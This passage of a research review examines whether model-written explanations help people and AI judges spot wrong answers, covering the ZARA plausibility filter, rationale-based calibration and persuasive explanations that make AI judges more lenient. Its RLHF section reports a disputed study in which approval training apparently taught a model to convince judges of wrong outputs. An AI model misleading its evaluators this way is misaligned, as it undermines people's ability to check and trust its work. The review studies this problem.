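The same researchers also watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. In this smaller study, ChatGPT chose the answers it explained. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of the initial tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, about the same as when they agreed with a right answer (5.97).

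Some participants did find the errors. One was working out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. They accepted ChatGPT's answer at first, then checked its sources and realized it had used the wrong board size. Another noticed that ChatGPT had given both 2008 and 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, and kept asking questions until they had the right answer. In both cases, the explanation helped because it contained a specific claim that the participant could check.

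Explanations can also help readers if their tone reflects how confident the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* simulated this by keeping only the ratings from its second experiment where the explanation's tone matched the model's own confidence. In this selection, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than with default explanations, for all three models. The improvement came from the model's estimate of its own reliability rather than from better arguments. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

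### Training that rewards approval

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce responses that people prefer. If people prefer long, confident explanations, this training can reward a model for writing them for every answer, right or wrong. This could be one reason default explanations sound more certain than the models are.

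*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) directly tests this worry. The researchers used RLHF to train a model to answer questions from the QuALITY dataset and solve programming problems from the APPS dataset. People then had three to ten minutes per item to judge whether outputs from before and after the training were correct. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as correct. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

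According to the abstract of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, RLHF made the model better at convincing judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

Later work has cast doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report major bugs in the training setup. They argue that the bugs made the setup unrealistic and gave the model easy ways to earn a high score without doing the task, which may explain much of the original finding. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. However, they don't dispute that optimizing a model for human feedback gives it an incentive to mislead people.

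Zhu, Truong and colleagues' results for Tulu 3.1-8B suggest that approval training has a harmful effect, but their raters were language models, and they compared stages of a single model's training. We therefore still don't know whether approval training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

In the experiment with Theta, the researchers added sources at random, so it gives much better evidence that the link between plausible rationales and correct answers weakens when judges can't check the content. The evidence that fluent writing weakens the link is less direct, because none of these experiments changed an explanation's fluency while keeping its content the same.

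## Automatic plausibility scores as a filter for correct answers

People can't rate every rationale a model writes, so researchers have built programs that approximate human ratings. Chen and colleagues used one to choose which of a model's own answers to add to its training data. If plausible rationales tend to accompany correct answers, as their study of human ratings suggested, the highest-scoring answers should mostly be correct, and they can be found without gold labels.

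### How ZARA scores a rationale

Their method, ZARA (Zero-shot Augmentation of Rationale-Answer pairs), treats plausibility as a problem of natural language inference, the task in E-SNLI. In that task, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Good programs for this task already existed, so the researchers only had to write a template for each dataset that turns the input, answer and rationale into a premise and a hypothesis.

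| Task | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation that counts as plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | The rationale, such as "you can't drive a computer" | The sentence the model chose as nonsensical, such as "I drove my computer to the gas station" | Contradiction |
| SBIC | The post | A statement that the post is offensive (or not) because of the rationale | Entailment |
| E-SNLI | The original premise, followed by the rationale | The original hypothesis | Whichever label the model gave |
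| ECQA | "Because", followed by the rationale | A statement that the answer to the question is the model's choice, such as "state park" | Entailment |

ComVE uses contradiction because a good rationale there refutes the chosen sentence.

Three inference models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BART) each give a probability for the required relation, and the plausibility score is the average:

s = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3

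All three had learned the task from MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and Chen and colleagues used them without further training.

A high score means something different on each task. On ComVE, the premise contains only the rationale, so the template doesn't test whether the rationale is true. "You can't drive a car" contradicts "I drove my car to the gas station" as strongly as the computer rationale contradicts the sentence it was written for. On ECQA, the rationale for "couch" ends by concluding that Danny might have been there, which probably raises the score regardless of how good the argument is.

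On E-SNLI, scoring with this template is close to answering the question again. The inference models receive the original premise and hypothesis, and the language model's answer only determines which of their probabilities is used as the score. A correct answer could therefore get a high score even with a useless rationale. The score would still help to select correct answers, but more because it rechecks the answer than because it measures the quality of the rationale.

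To set a cut-off, the researchers scored the human-written rationales in the training data, all of which should be plausible. They counted how many passed at different cut-offs and chose the cut-off just before the largest drop in that number. The cut-off was 0.9 for ComVE, E-SNLI and ECQA, and 0.8 for SBIC.

### How well the scores track people's ratings

To compare the scores with the ratings from their human study, Chen and colleagues ranked the rated pairs for each task by score and split them into four equal groups. The median human rating generally rose from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, most clearly on ComVE and SBIC.

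On E-SNLI, human ratings varied widely within the top group. The researchers suggest that the inference models rely on superficial patterns in MultiNLI that are unrelated to plausibility. The template could also explain this variation, because correct answers with poor rationales would be in the top group along with those with good rationales.

The researchers also tested directly whether high-scoring answers are more often correct. They compared the accuracy of three equally large sets of answers: those ZARA selected, a random sample and the lowest-scoring ones. For all three model sizes and all four tasks, ZARA's selection was the most accurate and the lowest-scoring set was the least accurate.

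### Training a model on its own selected answers

ZARA uses the selected answers for self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. For each split of the data, the procedure is:

1. Train a model on the 48 labelled examples.
2. Have it answer and explain 350 questions from other splits, without their gold labels.
3. Keep the pairs that score above the cut-off, and drop some from over-represented labels to balance the set.
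4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the 48 examples plus the selected pairs.
5. Test this second model on the split's own test questions.

The table gives results for three sizes of UnifiedQA, averaged over 60 splits. Accuracy is in per cent, and changes are in percentage points.

| Task | 3B accuracy before | 3B accuracy after | 3B change | 770M change | 200M change | Pairs added per split (3B) |
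|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 89.0 | 93.7 | +4.7 | +5.9 | +6.8 | 192 |
| SBIC | 71.7 | 76.1 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +5.4 | 108 |
| E-SNLI | 87.4 | 89.5 | +2.1 | +1.2 | +3.0 | 98 |
| ECQA | 65.9 | 70.0 | +4.1 | +0.4 | −1.9 | 48 |

The gain on ComVE is larger than it looks, because the 3B model made 43% fewer errors. On ECQA, it made 12% fewer.

The smallest model got worse on ECQA. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the smaller models forget commonsense knowledge. But ZARA added only about 13 pairs per split for this model, so errors in those pairs may also have contributed. The model answered only 41.4% of ECQA questions correctly before self-training. If passing the cut-off tripled the odds of a correct answer, about 68% of the smallest model's selected answers would be correct, compared with 85% of the 3B model's. The same filter can therefore give a weak model much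 worse training data than it gives a strong one.

The answers improved more than the explanations did. FEB's automatic explanation metric measures similarity to human-written explanations and gives zero for wrong answers, so it rises whenever accuracy does. Dividing it by accuracy gives the average similarity for correct answers only, and for the 3B model that average changed by less than one point on every task.

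It is also unclear how much the plausibility scores contributed. Chen and colleagues compared ZARA with models that had no extra training data, but not with models retrained on randomly selected answers or on the answers the model was most confident about. Either kind of retraining might have produced part of the gain. On E-SNLI, the second model may also have benefited indirectly from MultiNLI, since the inference models had learned the same task from far more than 48 examples.

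They ran only one round of self-training. A model trained on high-scoring rationales may start writing them for its wrong answers too, which would make the scores less useful in a second round.

### Checking the rationale against a passage

Ye and Durrett also used rationales to improve a model's answers automatically, but they estimated factuality instead of plausibility.

On their synthetic questions, where simple rules can check factuality exactly, they went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order, each with its own rationale, and chose the first answer whose rationale was factual. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Checking only whether the rationale supported the answer would have helped much less, because only 12 of InstructGPT's 250 original rationales on these questions were inconsistent with their answers.

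An exact check is impossible on ordinary text, so for the other two datasets they measured word overlap. On Adversarial HotpotQA, each sentence E of the rationale gets the highest share of its words that appear in any one paragraph P:

V(E) = max over P of |E ∩ P| / |E|

The rationale's score, v, is the lowest score among its sentences, since one false sentence makes the whole rationale nonfactual. On E-SNLI, v is instead the share of the rationale's words that appear in the premise.

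Ye and Durrett acknowledge that word overlap is a weak test of truth. When InstructGPT called the photographer Yelena Yemchuk Croatian instead of Ukrainian, one wrong word made the rationale false. In a ten-word sentence, such an error would lower the score only from 1 to 0.9.

They then trained a calibrator, a small program that adjusts the model's probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p contains the model's original probabilities and p̂ contains the adjusted ones. The calibrator learns the weights W and b from labelled examples, and softmax converts the result into probabilities that add up to 1. Leaving out v gives an ordinary calibrator that uses only the probabilities, and comparing the two calibrators shows how much the rationale adds.

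On E-SNLI, InstructGPT was 59.4% accurate without calibration. With 128 labelled examples, the ordinary calibrator raised accuracy to 65.4%, and the one with word overlap raised it to 68.5%. The rationale therefore accounted for about a third of the gain. With only 32 labelled examples, accuracy was about the same with word overlap (64.2%) as without it (64.4%).

Even this gain doesn't show that rationales with more overlap accompany correct answers. The formula adds a fixed multiple of v to the score of each label, whichever label the model chose. It can learn, for example, that rationales which repeat the premise tend to go with entailment. That would improve accuracy even if overlap were unrelated to the rationale's quality.

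On Adversarial HotpotQA, the calibrator re-ranked the answers by confidence without changing them. Ye and Durrett measured the ranking by the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions the model answers, starting with those it is most confident about. The area was 64.4 without calibration and 68.8 with a calibrator trained on 64 labelled examples.

If a model's accuracy is A, a random ranking has an expected area of A and a perfect ranking has an area of A(1 − ln A). InstructGPT's average accuracy was 58.2%, so these areas are about 58 and 90. Ranking by InstructGPT's own probabilities gave an area about a fifth of the way from random to perfect, and adding word overlap raised this to about a third.

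Newer models can also state their confidence in words, but filtering by stated confidence may not select more accurate answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models rated their confidence as high, medium or low, and these ratings did not predict whether an answer was correct. They did predict how much the explanation helped in predicting the model's behaviour, though not consistently for smaller models. Filtering by them could therefore select more informative explanations.

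### A filter trained on people's verdicts

A filter can also be trained directly on human ratings. Wiegreffe and colleagues used their judges' ratings of GPT-3's explanations to train T0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to predict whether an explanation is acceptable, given the question and the gold label. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, and the filter chose the one it rated most likely to be acceptable.

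The table shows how often each method chose an explanation that all three people accepted.

| Method of choosing | Commonsense questions | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Filter that receives only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-3's own probabilities | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

A filter that saw only the explanation, without the question or the answer, achieved more than half of the full filter's advantage over random choice. Features of the text alone, such as grammar, therefore predict much of what people accept. The rest depends on how the explanation relates to the question. For the question of where there would be an auditorium with only one person speaking, for example, the gold label is "university campus". GPT-3's most probable explanation was that auditoriums are for lectures, with no mention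 of a campus. The filter chose an explanation that mentioned one.

When the filter replaced GPT-3's default explanation with another, people rated the replacements more informative and more supportive of the label on average. But they also rated them less grammatical and, for commonsense questions, less factual. For spotting wrong answers, the loss in factuality matters more than the gains, since Ye and Durrett found factuality to be the better guide to correctness.

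The filter can't select correct answers in this study because every explanation supports the gold label. Someone could give the filter a model's own answer instead, but the filter's training data included no explanations of wrong answers. It would probably accept the couch rationale, which is clear and relevant and supports its answer.

### AI judges who read the explanation

General-purpose models now often judge other models' answers, with or without an explanation. As described earlier, plain explanations made the 14 AI judges studied by Cai and colleagues more willing to accept any answer. The researchers also tested other kinds of explanation while keeping the answers fixed. They used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of these correctly and 96 incorrectly.

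The table gives averages over the 14 judges. A negative change in the criterion means greater willingness to accept answers.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in criterion | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
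| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

None of the changes in average d′ is distinguishable from zero. Deliberate persuasion with 41 techniques had no more effect than a plain justification.

The last two rows are controls. The generic text, which described a careful examination of the image without mentioning anything specific, made judges slightly stricter. Reasoning borrowed from another question made all 14 judges much stricter. So the judges responded to whether an explanation supported the answer, not just to its presence. This is close to judging plausibility, and it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

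Explanations also led judges to accept wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of these answers when they came with an ordinary or persuasive explanation, compared with 10% when they came with generic text. Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from this effect. On a separate set of easy questions, judges answered 93.2% correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 83.7% to 76.9%.

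Two judges rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with plain justifications, but generic text made it stricter by about the same amount, so the content of the explanation hardly mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to 38.5%, and its d′ rose by 0.50. Generic text raised d′ by 0.29, so the content can explain only part of the improvement. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, both judges rejected slightly fewer wrong answers with plain justifications than without.

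Cai and colleagues tried five remedies, each a single sentence added to the judge's instructions. The table shows averages for ten judges given persuasive explanations. The d′ values are approximate because they come from the average rejection rates.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 |
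| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 |
| *No explanation and no added instruction* | *40.2%* | *22.5%* | *0.51* |

The best remedy recovered less than half of the lost rejections. It worked mainly by making judges stricter overall, which moved the criterion back without noticeably improving discriminability. Results varied between judges. The instruction to be conservative almost doubled the share of wrong answers that Gemma 3-12B rejected, from 25.8% to 48.5%, but slightly lowered the share for InternVL3.5-8B.

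Language models that judge text have a similar weakness. Tu, Ni and Bi found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) that weak judges such as Qwen3-8B accepted more answers after reading the reasoning behind them. On school arithmetic problems, some accepted nearly every answer. The researchers note that reasoning can remain coherent after an early mistake. One model, asked about the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns", placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a consistent explanation based on that album.

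A judge that already has the evidence may gain little even from an accurate rationale. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) gave a model questions that require several facts, along with the relevant evidence and a proposed answer to each. Adding an accurate rationale changed the accuracy of the model's final answers by at most one percentage point. The share of answers it considered supported changed by at most three points. Rationales with factual errors had a larger effect.

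### Why a score can help in one setting and mislead in another

ZARA's scores picked out answers that were more accurate than average, while explanations made Cai and colleagues' AI judges accept more wrong answers. These results are compatible, partly because the two studies used different baselines. ZARA's selection was compared with a random one, so any information about correctness counted as success. Cai and colleagues compared the judges' performance on the same image with and without an explanation, so only information that the explanation added could count.

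The studies also used the judgements differently, which matters because general leniency harms accept-or-reject verdicts but not rankings. Suppose an explanation adds 0.2 to a judge's confidence in every answer, right or wrong. A judge who accepts every answer above 0.5 will accept more wrong ones, but someone who keeps the 100 answers with the highest confidence will keep the same 100. ZARA does use a fixed cut-off, but the researchers set it from the scores of good rationales, so a uniform rise in scores would have raised the cut-off too.

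ZARA can also set aside doubtful answers, which a judge who has to rule on every answer can't do. On ECQA, it kept only about 48 of the 3B model's 350 answers.

It also matters which model wrote the explanations. UnifiedQA, with 48 training examples, often wrote a poor rationale when its answer was wrong, at least on ComVE and SBIC. GPT-5.4 mini could write a coherent case for almost anything. Cai and colleagues scored its explanations with an inference model much like those in ZARA and a template similar to the one for ECQA. Plain justifications had an average entailment probability of 0.695, compared with 0.002 for generic text and 0.032 for reasoning from another question, so the score easily detected irrelevant explanations. But the explanations of the 96 wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.43, which is what they would average if those of the 84 correct answers had all scored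 1. A filter of this kind would therefore probably let many wrong answers through.

The best results came from comparing the rationale with outside evidence. Ye and Durrett's exact check worked because the passage could contradict the rationale. On E-SNLI, ZARA's inference models had the original sentences, so they could largely assess the answer without relying on the rationale. In both cases, the benefit may have come more from the evidence than from how convincing the rationale was.

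Researchers could measure this by scoring the same answers with and without their rationales, then comparing how well each set of scores ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For ZARA, E-SNLI would be the easiest dataset to start with, because the template still works without a rationale.
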